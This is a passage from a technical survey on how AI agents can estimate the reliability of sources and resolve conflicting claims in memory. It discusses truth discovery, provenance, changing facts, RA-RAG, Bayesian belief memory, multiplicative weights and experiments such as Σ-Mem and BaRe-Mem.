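| 3 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 2.8 | −4.5 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.4 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

Programs 3 and 5 extracted "Kenya" from the seventh page, which contains nothing about nationality. The votes add up to 2.8 + 0 − 4.6 − 0.7 − 0.15 = −2.65. Starting from even odds, this gives a probability of 0.07 that the page contains the claim. Program 1 almost never misses a claim, so its failure to extract this one is strong evidence that the claim isn't there.

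The model then estimates the truth from what the pages probably state. Suppose each page is right 60% of the time and there are ten possible wrong answers. Each page then adds log(10 × 0.6/0.4) = 2.7 to the score of the answer it states, so "USA" scores 10.8 from four pages and "Kenya" scores 5.4 from two, which gives "USA" a probability of 0.995. This breaks the tie because the model gives little weight to programs 4 and 5, which produced six of the 12 "Kenya" readings but only two of the 12 "USA" readings.

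Finally, the model updates the reliability of each page *w*:

*A*(*w*) = Σ *c* · *t* / Σ *c*.

The sums cover every claim that any program extracted from the page. For each claim, *c* is the probability that the page makes it, and *t* is the probability that it is true. A likely misreading has a small *c*, so it hardly affects the page's score. The procedure re-estimates the programs' error rates in the same way and repeats all the steps.

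Dong and colleagues applied this to 2.8 billion extracted facts. Without known facts, separating the two kinds of error reduced the mean squared error from 0.131 to 0.105. They checked 100 websites with scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Twelve of the other 15 had too many trivial facts. For example, a Hindi film site listed the language of each film as Hindi. An agent could similarly overrate a colleague for always being right about trivial facts, such as which day it is.

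#### When one model does all the reading

The method works by comparing several programs' readings of the same page, but an agent usually has one model read everything once. With only one reading of each text, the agent can't tell from the table whether the source or the reader made a mistake.

Suppose the supplier is right 95% of the time, but its dates are in a badly formatted table that the model reads correctly only 80% of the time. If every misreading produces a false date, the supplier's apparent reliability is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. A colleague who is right 85% of the time and writes clear emails, which the model reads correctly 98% of the time, has an apparent reliability of 0.83, so the agent would wrongly rank the colleague above the supplier.

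The combined figure is right for judging notes already in memory, because they contain both kinds of error. It no longer applies when the agent rereads the original text or a better model takes over the reading. A second model could provide another reading, but its mistakes may correlate with the first model's. Keeping the original text and checking it when a claim matters is better, and an agent can do this more easily than Google could for two billion pages.

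### An agent's summaries are not new sources

Agents also write notes based on their earlier notes. Suppose the supplier's web page, with reliability 0.6, says that the meeting will take place at the supplier's office. The assistant records this, repeats it in a weekly summary, and copies it from there into a travel plan. The memory now has three entries that agree. If the assistant counts them as independent claims of reliability 0.6, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 and the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.77, even though the copies add no new evidence.

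The reliability estimates also become less accurate, as they did when the colleague copied a web page. Here, though, the agent made the copies itself and could have recorded that it did.

The assistant can keep *provenance*, a record of where each stored claim came from and what it was derived from. Only the original claims should enter the vote, not copies of them or conclusions drawn from them. If the assistant works out a departure time from a meeting time and a train timetable, that time is only as well supported as those two claims, however often the assistant writes it down.

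Correcting a memory also requires provenance. *PACMI* (2026) presents a method that follows provenance links to invalidate notes derived from a memory that is no longer valid. In a test with 100 cases and 300 questions, the method made the state of the memory more accurate but did not significantly improve the final answers. The benefit may be larger in a memory with longer chains of notes, but the test doesn't establish that.

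### Facts that change

The methods described so far assume that each item has one fixed answer. If a supplier's contact person changes in March, a January claim naming the old contact was true when the source made it. A method that ignores time will count that claim as an error and lower its estimate of the source's reliability.

*Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, distinguishes out-of-date data from erroneous data. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, the paper's model describes a source by its coverage, exactness and freshness. Roughly, coverage is how many of the changes the source records, exactness is how often its records are right, and freshness is how soon it records a change. A company directory published every three months may have high exactness but low freshness, which makes it good evidence about last quarter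 but weak evidence about today.

Singh's belief memory contains a simple dynamic model. For each item, it keeps a probability for each of *K* possible values. While no new claims arrive, the probabilities drift toward equality:

*p*ₜ(*v*) = λ^Δ*t* · *p*₀(*v*) + (1 − λ^Δ*t*) / *K*.

Here Δ*t* is the time since the last claim, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more stable facts. This calculation is correct if, in each period, the true value has a 1 − λ chance of being redrawn at random from the *K* possibilities. When a new claim arrives, the model updates these probabilities according to the claim's reliability, again treating every wrong answer as equally likely. This is called a hidden Markov model because the truth changes unobserved and the claims give only noisy evidence of it.

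Suppose the contact person is either Ines or Tomas. The secretary, with reliability 0.9, names Ines, and later the colleague, with reliability 0.6, names Tomas. With λ = 0.9 per month, the result depends on the gap between the two claims:

| Gap | Belief in Ines before the colleague's claim | Belief in Ines afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 12 months | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 24 months | 0.53 | 0.43 |

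A rule that keeps the newest value would always choose Tomas, while a weighted vote without time would always choose Ines. For a birthplace, λ should be 1, so that the age of a claim doesn't matter. Singh allows a different λ for each attribute, but the experiments never triggered the drift, so they don't show how well it works.

To estimate reliability as well, the agent must score each source by the average probability that its claims were true when the source made them, given all the evidence, including later claims. If three sources name Tomas in April and nobody names Ines again, Tomas probably took over, and the secretary's January claim can still count as correct. With only one claim for each name, the agent can't tell whether Tomas took over or one of the sources was wrong.

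Some facts stop being true even when no newer claim replaces them. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) includes facts with a fixed end, facts that change and then change back, and conflicting statements with no wording to indicate a correction. If the colleague is covering for the manager until 30 June, that stops being true on 1 July without anyone announcing it. The table therefore needs to record the period each claim covers as well as when it was made.

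A change in one item can also invalidate another. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios and found that models struggle to recognise when a change in one aspect of a user's life should invalidate related memories. For example, a user who moves to another city probably no longer goes to the same gym. Truth discovery that treats items separately would miss this, because no source has made a new claim about the gym.

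Even after the agent has worked out which value is current, showing the model the old one can lead to wrong answers. Poikarayil and colleagues gave two models four statements each, including the current answer, and told them that later statements replace earlier ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the other three statements were unrelated. When the outdated answer replaced one of these, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. The outdated answers often matched real-world facts that the models already knew, which may explain part of the drop. Both models are also small. Still, an agent can avoid the problem by labelling old values as superseded and retrieving them only for questions about the past.

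### Conflicts with no single right answer

Some conflicts remain even after the agent has recorded times correctly. Yang and colleagues distinguish three kinds in their benchmark of conflicts with no single answer. In the first, a preference depends on context, such as whether the user is writing to a client or a friend. In the second, the user's behaviour keeps switching, as when they repeatedly adopt and abandon an exercise routine. In the third, sources disagree and nobody knows which one should prevail.

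Truth discovery handles the first two badly. If a user prefers detailed messages for contracts and short ones for updates, both claims are true, but a method designed to find a single answer will pick one and treat the other as an error. A majority vote isn't decisive here either, since it was tied in 28% of the context-dependent cases and had a margin of at most one vote in 71.5%.

Reliability estimates could help with some but not all of the third kind. In one case, a written insurance policy and a verbal exception give different rules for a claim. Which rule applies depends on whether the person who granted the exception had the right to do so, and a record of accurate statements wouldn't settle that.

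It is often better to ask a question or give an answer that covers both possibilities. Yang and colleagues gave five models all the relevant memories and had them respond to such conflicts. The models usually noticed the conflict but were worst at asking for the missing information. The researchers then had three of the models choose an action, such as committing to an answer, making it conditional, asking, verifying or suggesting a reversible trial, before writing a reply. All three matched their confidence to the evidence better. An agent should be able to make the same choice from the output of truth discovery, so it needs the probabilities of all the candidate answers and a way to mark an item as dependent on context.

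### A working system for document collections

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes RA-RAG, the closest existing system to truth discovery on an agent's memory. RA-RAG is designed for models that answer questions from retrieved documents. It builds a claim table from free text and estimates source reliability without known answers, but it doesn't store memories across sessions.

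The system starts with a set of factual questions. For each question, it searches each source's documents separately and has a language model answer from what it finds, and these answers are the claims. If a source has nothing relevant, the model should reply "I don't know", which leaves that cell of the table empty. Another model groups answers that imply each other, so that different wordings of an answer count as the same value.

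The estimation uses Li and Yu's iterative weighted majority voting, which alternates between taking a weighted vote and scoring each source on how often it matches the winning answers. Empty cells don't count toward a source's estimated reliability *w*ᵢ. Because these questions have more than two possible answers, the weight is no longer 2*p* − 1 but

*v*ᵢ = *N* · *w*ᵢ − 1,

where *N*, the number of sources, stands in for the number of possible answers. Later, to answer a new question, it goes down the list of sources from the most reliable and stops when four have given a relevant answer.

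In one example, six sources are asked when a television series returned. One answers November 2017, two answer November 2018 in different formats, and three don't know. The estimated reliabilities are 0.89 for the source that answers 2017 and 0.26 and 0.32 for the two that answer 2018. The weights are therefore 4.34 for 2017 and 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48 for 2018. The system correctly chooses 2017, while a majority vote chooses 2018.

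#### When the reader already knows the answer

Hwang and colleagues also had to account for the model giving answers that a source's documents don't support. When the retrieved documents were irrelevant, Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer 26% of the time, apparently from its training, and a wrong answer 23% of the time. Crediting these answers to the source would measure the model's knowledge instead of the source's reliability.

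A filter that checks whether the documents support the answer reduced these figures to 4% and 5%. It mattered most for unreliable sources with few relevant documents. In a test with four such sources and one good one, accuracy was 49.0% without the filter and 53.7% with it, compared with 54.1% when the system was given the true reliabilities. An agent that writes notes using both documents and its model's training needs a similar check, or its sources will get credit for information that came from the model.

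#### Test design and results

The main tests used questions from three standard data sets. For each question, Hwang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write documents supporting the correct answer and nine wrong answers. They then built artificial sources with chosen reliabilities, each covering a given question with probability 0.6. From each data set, they used 200 questions to estimate reliability and another 1,400 to test the answers.

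The table shows the percentage of correct answers on one data set, Natural Questions, with nine sources. Good sources were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time.

| Method | 1 bad source | 3 bad | 5 bad | 7 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, ignoring sources | 61.2 | 50.3 | 40.9 | 29.4 |
| Majority vote | 74.0 | 68.6 | 55.7 | 32.7 |
| RA-RAG | 73.7 | 71.7 | 67.2 | 55.8 |
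| Vote with known reliabilities | 74.5 | 71.9 | 67.0 | 55.8 |

RA-RAG was about as accurate as a vote that used known reliabilities, so 200 questions were enough to estimate the weights. Estimating them made no difference when nearly all the sources were good, but it raised accuracy 23 percentage points above majority voting when seven of the nine sources were bad.

This works with seven bad sources, even though the average reliability is only 0.28, because each bad source chose its wrong answers independently. A source that is right 10% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over nine wrong answers is guessing at random among ten. Bad sources therefore seldom agree, and the two good sources can be identified because they do. Hwang and colleagues call the bad sources adversaries, but seven real adversaries would probably all give the same wrong answer.

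#### The trial on real sources

Hwang and colleagues then tried the estimation step on claims from two politicians and a social media account that posts breaking news. They turned each claim into a yes/no question, retrieved 20 results from Google News, and had GPT-4o-mini answer from each source. To establish the truth, they used fact-checkers' verdicts for the politicians and checked the account's posts by hand.

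| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | True reliability | Correct verdicts on individual claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 | 93.2% |
| News account | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 | 79.5% |

The estimates are close, but three sources are a small sample, and the search results for the politicians may have included published fact-checks. The verdicts on the news account were not much more accurate than assuming every post was true, which would have been right 73.8% of the time.

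The researchers also resampled the account's posts to give true reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 and found a correlation of 0.991 with the estimates. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the correlation would be close to 1 even for a mediocre checker. If the system accepts a fraction *a* of true posts and *b* of false ones, the expected estimate is *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*), which is a straight line in the true reliability *p*.

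The main obstacle for an agent is that too few sources cover the same fact. News organisations write about politicians' claims, but only a few people know when the supplier's meeting takes place. Hwang and colleagues name specialised topics as a weakness for the same reason. Their system also estimates reliability in advance and needs periodic updates, so it would keep rating a good account as reliable for some time after someone hacked it.

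### Belief memory with and without reliabilities

Singh's experiments come closer to an agent's memory because the claims arrive over time in conversation. The system updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule after each claim, as in the dynamic model above. Singh tested whether Bayesian updating helps by replacing it with a rule that keeps the newest value.

On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations between two people, Bayesian updating made no useful difference compared with using the newest value. On 385 questions from three of the conversations, a judge model accepted 69.6% of the answers with Bayesian updating and 72.5% with the newest value. A stricter measure, word overlap, gave scores of 36.8 and 36.3. Listing every value the system had seen for an attribute helped more, since some questions ask for all the places a person has visited.

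Singh gives two reasons for this result. Most of the questions concern facts that are stated once or that change, so the newest value is usually right. The system had also assigned the same reliability to every claim. Bayesian updating then can't give more weight to a careful statement than to a careless one, and it mostly follows recent or repeated values.

Singh therefore had a model estimate each claim's reliability from its wording. Phrases such as "I think" lowered the estimate, and words such as "confirmed" raised it. The estimates averaged 0.95 for confident statements and 0.23 for hesitant ones. The new test had 60 short scenarios of five kinds. In each scenario, people made true and false statements about something, and the system had to give the current value of what they described. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

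| Scenario | Bayesian, with reliabilities | Newest value | Most frequent value | Model reading all statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fact, with noise | 100 | 42 | 100 | 75 |
| Reliable and unreliable claims conflict | 100 | 25 | 0 | 83 |
| Clear change | 100 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Recent change | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| False claims are confident, true ones hesitant | 0 | 42 | 50 | 17 |

Over the first four kinds, Bayesian updating averaged 100, compared with 67 for keeping the newest value and 90 for the model that read everything. Bayesian updating ignored hesitant false claims but accepted confident updates, which neither simple rule could do.

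The method scored perfectly on those four kinds of scenario, but Singh built them so that confident wording went with truth. In the fifth kind, where confident wording went with falsehood, the method failed every time. The result therefore confirms that the update works when it is given good reliabilities. It doesn't establish that wording supplies good reliabilities in real conversations, where a careless colleague may sound certain about everything and an attacker can write "confirmed".

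The test also involved no truth discovery. The reliabilities came from individual sentences, not from how often each speaker had been right, and the system never revised them after learning more. Singh proposes testing the method next on real dialogues in which people correct themselves.

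## How well can an agent learn whom to trust from verified outcomes?

Singh's system never checked its reliability estimates against what turned out to be true, but an agent can often do so. For example, the meeting takes place on one of the three dates, an invoice shows the price, or the manager corrects a mistake. Once an item is verified, the agent can mark every source that made a claim about it as right or wrong. Twenty labelled questions were enough for Berti-Equille to pick a good source, but an assistant may need months to collect 20 verified claims from one colleague.

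### Counting right and wrong claims

The simplest learner keeps two numbers for each source: *r*, the number of its verified claims that were right, and *w*, the number that were wrong. If the agent starts by treating every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, Bayes' rule turns these counts into a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown probability. Its mean is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *w* + 2).

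If a source has made eight right claims and two wrong ones, its estimated reliability is 9/12 = 0.75. The added counts work as in the five-item example, except that the agent now knows which claims were right. The estimate is still very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.94.

An agent needs many verified claims to estimate a source's reliability precisely. If a source with reliability *p* has *n* verified claims, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a reliability of 0.8, the standard error is 0.09 after 20 claims, 0.04 after 100 and 0.02 after 400. To distinguish this source from one with reliability 0.75 by two standard errors, the agent would need about 550 verified claims from each.

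The verified items must also be a fair sample. Suppose the colleague is right 90% of the time, and the manager points out every mistake but confirms only one correct claim in three. Out of 100 claims, the agent learns that 10 were wrong and 30 were right, so its estimate of the colleague's accuracy settles at 75%, and more feedback of this kind won't correct it. Checking a few randomly chosen claims would avoid this bias. The verification must also be independent of the claim, so the calendar can't verify the date in the colleague's email if the secretary copied it from that email.

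#### Forgetting old evidence

A plain count gives a claim from three years ago the same weight as one from yesterday, which is a mistake if the source's reliability has changed. A common remedy is to multiply both counts by a *forgetting factor* γ, slightly below 1, before adding each new outcome. The latest claim then counts as 1, the one before it as γ, the one before that as γ², and so on.

Forgetting limits how precise the estimate can be. After a long run, the weighted record is only as informative as (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) equally weighted claims. The table shows the trade-off for a source of reliability 0.8, ignoring the two added counts. The last column gives the number of verified claims needed to move the estimate halfway to the source's new reliability after a change.

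| Forgetting factor | Equivalent number of claims | Standard error | Claims to move halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 19 | 0.09 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 0.06 | 14 |
| 0.98 | 99 | 0.04 | 35 |
| 1 (no forgetting), after 100 claims | 100 | 0.04 | 100 |

With a factor of 0.90, the agent notices a change within a few claims, but its estimate is never more precise than a simple count over about 20 claims. With a factor of 0.98, if a source's reliability drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the agent still estimates it at about 0.6 after 34 more verified claims. No setting is both fast and precise, so the factor should depend on how often a source is likely to change and how much harm a wrong estimate would do.

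### Following the best source

Even if an agent knows exactly how reliable each source is, a weighted vote can settle a disagreement wrongly when sources copy each other. *Multiplicative weights*, a standard method for following expert advice, does not require the sources' errors to be independent. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006), a textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, covers the method.

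Every source starts with a weight of 1. For each item, the agent picks a source at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and adopts that source's claim. When the agent learns the truth, it multiplies the weight of every source that was wrong by *e*^(−η), where η is a fixed learning rate. Suppose there are *N* sources and *T* items, and the best single source makes *L*\* mistakes. The agent's expected number of mistakes is then at most

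*L*\* + ln(*N*)/η + η*T*/8.

The proof follows the total weight of all the sources, which starts at *N* and can never fall below the weight of the best source, *e*^(−η*L*\*). When the agent has a probability *q* of being wrong, a fraction *q* of the weight belongs to sources that are wrong, and reducing that weight lowers the logarithm of the total by at least η*q* − η²/8. The agent therefore can't make many more mistakes than the best source, because the total would then fall below that source's own weight.

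Setting η to √(8 ln(*N*)/*T*) makes the bound as small as possible:

expected mistakes ≤ *L*\* + √(*T* ln(*N*)/2).

The second term bounds the *regret*, the number of extra mistakes compared with following the best source from the start. With ten sources and 1,000 items, the bound is 34 mistakes, or 3.4 percentage points of accuracy. With 100 items it is 11 points, and with 20 items it is 24 points, which is too loose to be much use. The guarantee depends on the random choice, because a rule that always adopts the answer with the most weight can make about twice as many mistakes as the best source.

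The proof holds regardless of why sources err or whether they err together. At the learning rate for ten sources and 1,000 items, each mistake reduces a source's weight by 13%. In the earlier case of two good sources and three copies of a poor web page, each good source would typically have about 60 times the weight of each copy after 100 verified items.

In return, the method requires the agent to learn the true answer to every item it counts, so that it can also score the sources it did not follow. The basic version also needs a claim from every source on every item, although variants allow sources to skip items. An agent may learn only whether the source it followed was right, for example when it sends the manager to an address and nobody is there. A version for this weaker feedback has a regret bound of √(2*TN* ln(*N*)). For ten sources and 1,000 items, that is 215 mistakes instead of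 34.

The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best single source. A majority vote of three independent sources, each with reliability 0.8, would be right 89.6% of the time, but the bound guarantees only close to 80%. If the best source changes over time, the comparison is even less useful, and the agent needs a variant that keeps some weight on every source so that a poor one can regain weight if it improves.

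### Sources that are good at different things

The best single source is a particularly poor standard when each source has its own strengths. In *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026), three small language models answered questions from six benchmarks. The best model overall was right 57.5% of the time, and a majority vote was right 59.1% of the time. Picking the best model for each benchmark would have given 60.8%.

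Σ-Mem learns such differences from correctness feedback, without anyone labelling the kind of question. A language model turns each question into a vector φ of length 1, so that similar questions get similar vectors. For each peer, meaning another model whose answers the system can use, it keeps a matrix *M*. After feedback, it updates the matrix:

*M* ← γ*M* + η*c*φφᵀ,

where *c* is 1 if the peer was right and −1 if it was wrong. The peer's score for a new question is φᵀ*M*φ. Written out, this is a sum over past questions in which each success adds, and each failure subtracts, an amount proportional to the squared similarity between the old question and the new one. The factor γ is the forgetting factor from before. Feng and colleagues prove that the ratio of signal to noise in the memory grows with √((1 + γ)/(1 − γ)), the square root of the equivalent number of claims in the table above.

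Sending each question to the peer with the highest score gave 60.7% accuracy, almost as high as always using the best peer for each benchmark. But this was only 1.6 percentage points better than a majority vote, and the method required feedback on all three peers after every question.

A memory of which peers were reliable can be worse than no memory when its evidence is mixed. In another test, the researchers changed which peer was reliable in a chosen share of cases, and a central model used the memory while judging the peers' answers. When they changed 90% of cases, the largest share tested, the memory raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 71.0% to 77.0%. When they changed 50%, half of the evidence favored the original pattern and half the changed one. The memory then lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 68.9% to 66.0%, and four of the five central models did worse with it than without it.

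#### Deciding whether to ask anyone

Σ-Mem always selects a peer, even if the agent would do better on its own. In *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026), the central model can consult six other language models or answer by itself, and it learns the reliability of all seven, including itself, from verified outcomes.

The method is a Bayesian linear regression. It describes each answer by a vector *x* that combines who gave it, what kind of question it answers, and what it contains. The last two parts come from the central model's internal activations. The regression predicts a score *s*, which is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, as *w*ᵀ*x* plus random noise. After each verified outcome, it updates the mean and uncertainty of the coefficients *w*. For a new answer, let μ be the predicted score and *v* the uncertainty due to limited data. The estimated probability that the answer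 is right is

*p* = Φ( μ / √(1 + *v*) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no evidence, μ is 0 and *p* is 0.5.

If *x* recorded only who gave the answer, the regression would depend only on how many answers were right and wrong. With a standard normal prior on the coefficient, eight right and two wrong give μ = 6/11 and *v* = 1/11, so *p* is 0.70, compared with 0.75 from the Beta count. In this case, *p* stays between about 0.16 and 0.84, however long the record. Similarly, in the experiments, advisers that were almost always wrong kept estimates of about 0.2. An agent can still use the estimates to rank advisers, but it should recalibrate them before using them as probabilities in a weighted vote.

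The method uses the estimates in two ways. It first reduces the central model's attention to the answers of less reliable advisers, relative to the best one. Because this adjustment is relative, it can't reveal that all the advisers are bad. The method therefore also estimates how accurate the central model would be if it consulted them:

*A* = *T*ρ + (1 − *T*)(κ − δ).

Here *T* is the highest reliability estimate among the advisers and κ is the model's estimated accuracy on its own. The other two quantities come from past consultations: ρ is the model's accuracy when it has trustworthy advice, and δ is how much bad advice lowers its accuracy. The model consults if *A* is at least κ. When good advice helps and bad advice hurts, this means that *T* must be at least

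δ / (ρ + δ − κ).

For example, if ρ is 0.85 and δ is 0.20, a model that is right 65% of the time on its own should consult if its best adviser has a reliability of at least 0.5. If the model is right 80% of the time on its own, the adviser's reliability should be at least 0.8.

Feng and colleagues tested this by replacing a share of the advisers' answers with fluent, relevant but wrong ones. The table shows Qwen3-14B's percentage accuracy on the six harder benchmarks.

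| Method | 0% misleading | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| Plain peer advice | 69.8 | 65.6 | 60.4 | 55.2 | 50.6 |
| Majority vote of advisers | 64.1 | 48.7 | 24.5 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| Reliability memory, always consulting | 75.6 | 72.1 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 54.7 |
| BaRe-Mem | 76.1 | 72.8 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 68.6 |
| *Questions on which BaRe-Mem consulted* | *90* | *83* | *76* | *61* | *21* |

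Reliability estimates helped at every level of misleading advice, but when 75% of the advice was misleading, a model that always consulted did worse than one working alone. When models could choose not to consult, all six central models stayed above their solo accuracy on these benchmarks at every level, by 1.5 to 2.8 points when all the advice was meant to be misleading. On three easier benchmarks, this option made little difference, because Qwen3-14B never fell below its solo accuracy with plain advice.

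The memory produced clear gains with verified outcomes for only about 170 questions, less than 1% of the total. But each outcome provided a score for six advisers and the central model at once, while an item in an assistant's memory may have claims from only one or two sources.

Two features of the test limit what it implies for an agent's memory. First, the share of misleading answers stayed the same within each run, so no adviser turned bad after a long good record. BaRe-Mem would be slow to lower its trust in such an adviser, because it has no forgetting factor and its estimates don't depend on the order of outcomes. Second, the central model could fall back on its own knowledge, because the questions covered science, language and common sense. An assistant has no such knowledge of when a supplier's meeting takes place, so if it chose not to rely on its sources, it would have to ask the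 manager or leave the item open.

The researchers also used BaRe-Mem to choose which worker model should handle each part of a larger task, and compared it with counting each worker's past successes. When an exact checker flagged every wrong answer so that the lead model could try another worker, BaRe-Mem completed 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points more tasks than counting did. Simple counts therefore capture much of what there is to learn. Replacing the lead model's own checks with exact ones made a bigger difference, raising BaRe-Mem's completion rate by 11.6 to 14.2 points. Even when the lead model did the checking, the memory learned from the true answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well an agent would learn from its own fallible checks.

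### What models do without an explicit method

A designer might let the language model weigh sources itself instead of estimating their reliability statistically. In experiments by Schuster and colleagues, 11 of 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. But when asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the models gave answers that significantly contradicted their actual choices in 38 of 195 comparisons.

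These preferences concern types of source, so they could at most supply a starting estimate for a source without a record. They can't show whether this colleague has been right about dates. Repetition also overrides them easily, as the repeated tables showed. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition usually didn't restore their original ranking of sources. Fine-tuning worked better, and for Gemma-3-4B, a small model, combining it with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

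#### Reading a record of past answers

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use a record of peers' past answers. The model saw five past questions with two peers' answers to each, then a new question with the same peers' answers. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. After training small models on this task, they swapped the peers on the new question only, so that the peer with the good record was now wrong. A model that relied on the record should then have done much worse.

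When the peers gave their reasoning, Qwen 2.5-3B mostly did not learn whom to trust. It learned to judge the new answers and largely ignored who gave them. Its accuracy went from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics problems and from 86.5% to 89.2% on programming problems. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7% on mathematics and 32.4% on programming, so it had not learned to rely on its own reasoning either.

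The remedy was to split the process into two steps. The model first sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer. It then sees the profiles and the new answers, but not the history. With training that also rewarded naming the reliable peer, Qwen 2.5-3B reached 100% on both tasks when the peers gave their reasoning. Larger models identified the reliable peer more than 85% of the time without training. They then relied on the record, and Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40% when the peers swapped roles. A source could exploit this reliance by building a good record and then giving false answers.

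The two-step design would suit an agent's memory because the agent could write the profiles in advance. But a peer that is always right is easy to judge from five past answers. Judging one with 16 right and 4 wrong answers across different kinds of item takes arithmetic, which a program can do exactly.

#### Acting on an estimate

An agent must also decide how to act on an estimate: rely on the source, run a check, or do the work itself. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests models on 324 scenarios, each with three such decisions in a row. Each scenario states the probabilities and costs, which determine the best action at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best action at all three steps in 96.9% of scenarios, and the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

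Many of the errors came from unnecessary tests. A test is worthwhile only if its result could change the next decision and save more than the test costs. In one scenario, testing a junior source cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by 0.046, but six of the seven models bought it. In the 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test, Claude Sonnet 5 tested 29 times. Across all the models, more than half of the unnecessary tests could not have reduced later costs at all.

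The same models missed chances to learn from ordinary work. In a route-planning scenario, reserving two advisers' routes had an expected immediate cost of 1.837, compared with 1.860 for reserving one. But using both routes reveals only whether at least one worked, while using one tests that adviser. Over all three steps, starting with one adviser had the lower expected cost, at 8.681 compared with 9.282 for starting with both. In 15 scenarios of this kind, GPT-5.6 Sol always chose the option with the lower expected total cost, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. Sonnet 5 did so once, although it readily bought equivalent information when the scenario offered it as an audit.

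Exact reliabilities did not consistently fix the model's decisions. When Chu and Huang supplied the correct probabilities for the partner's condition on 24 of the scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but got three decisions wrong that it had previously got right. An agent with good estimates may therefore make better decisions by calculating the expected cost of each option in code than by giving the model the probabilities and letting it choose.

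### Learning from plausibility

The history in Zhou and colleagues' task contained past questions and answers but no verified outcomes, so the model had to infer which past answers were right. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, distinguish two ways to learn about a source. *Outcome-based* updating compares the source's claims with what turned out to be true, while *expectation-based* updating compares them with what the learner already believes. Expectation-based updating needs no verified outcomes, but it allows a source to gain trust just by repeating the learner's opinions.

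People appear to learn this way. In experiments reported in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, participants rated a source as more reliable after it made an expected claim and less reliable after an unexpected one. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch also found support for a formal model of this behaviour by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann.

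In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. Let *h* be the learner's belief that a statement is true, *r* the probability that the source is reliable, and *a* the probability that a random source would assert the statement. After the source asserts it, the probability that the source is reliable becomes

*hr* / ( *hr* + (1 − *r*)*a* ).

Suppose *r* and *a* are both 0.5. If the agent already gave the statement a probability of 0.9, the source's probability of being reliable rises to 0.64. If the agent gave the statement 0.1, the source's probability falls to 0.17. In general, the source's probability rises whenever *h* is greater than *a*, whether or not the statement is true.

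The philosopher Erik Olsson's model allows any reliability from 0 to 1, including sources that are usually wrong. If all values are equally likely at first, the estimate after one claim is (1 + *h*)/3, where *h* is the agent's probability that the claim is true. A claim with a probability of 0.9 counts as 0.9 of a right answer and 0.1 of a wrong one, and raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.63. The maximisation step of the Dawid-Skene method splits answers the same way. Truth discovery is thus a form of expectation-based updating, but its expectations come from what other sources claim. A learner that hears from only one source has to rely on its earlier beliefs.

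#### When a belief and a source support each other

Repetition makes this worse if the learner updates after each claim and then discards it, which is how simulations usually apply Olsson's model. Suppose a source asserts the same statement five times. The table compares updating one claim at a time with a single calculation over all five, for two agents that start with the same view of the source but different beliefs about the statement.

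| | Belief in the statement | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, at the start | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| After five separate updates | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| After one joint calculation | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Second agent, at the start | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| After five separate updates | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| After one joint calculation | 0.40 | 0.43 |

With separate updates, the first agent becomes fairly sure that the statement is true and the second that it is false, although both heard the same thing. Each update raises or lowers trust in the source based on the agent's current belief, then uses that trust to strengthen the belief. The joint calculation leaves both beliefs unchanged, because five identical assertions fit a reliable source and a true statement exactly as well as an unreliable source and a false one.

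Merdes and colleagues explain that the difference arises because the separate updates ignore that, after one report, the truth of the statement and the reliability of the source are no longer independent. Treating them as independent gives some evidence too much weight and some too little, and makes the result depend on the order of the reports. Merdes and colleagues regard the joint calculation as correct but unrealistic for people, who would have to remember every past report and redo the calculation after each new one. An AI agent that stores its claims in a table can do this easily.

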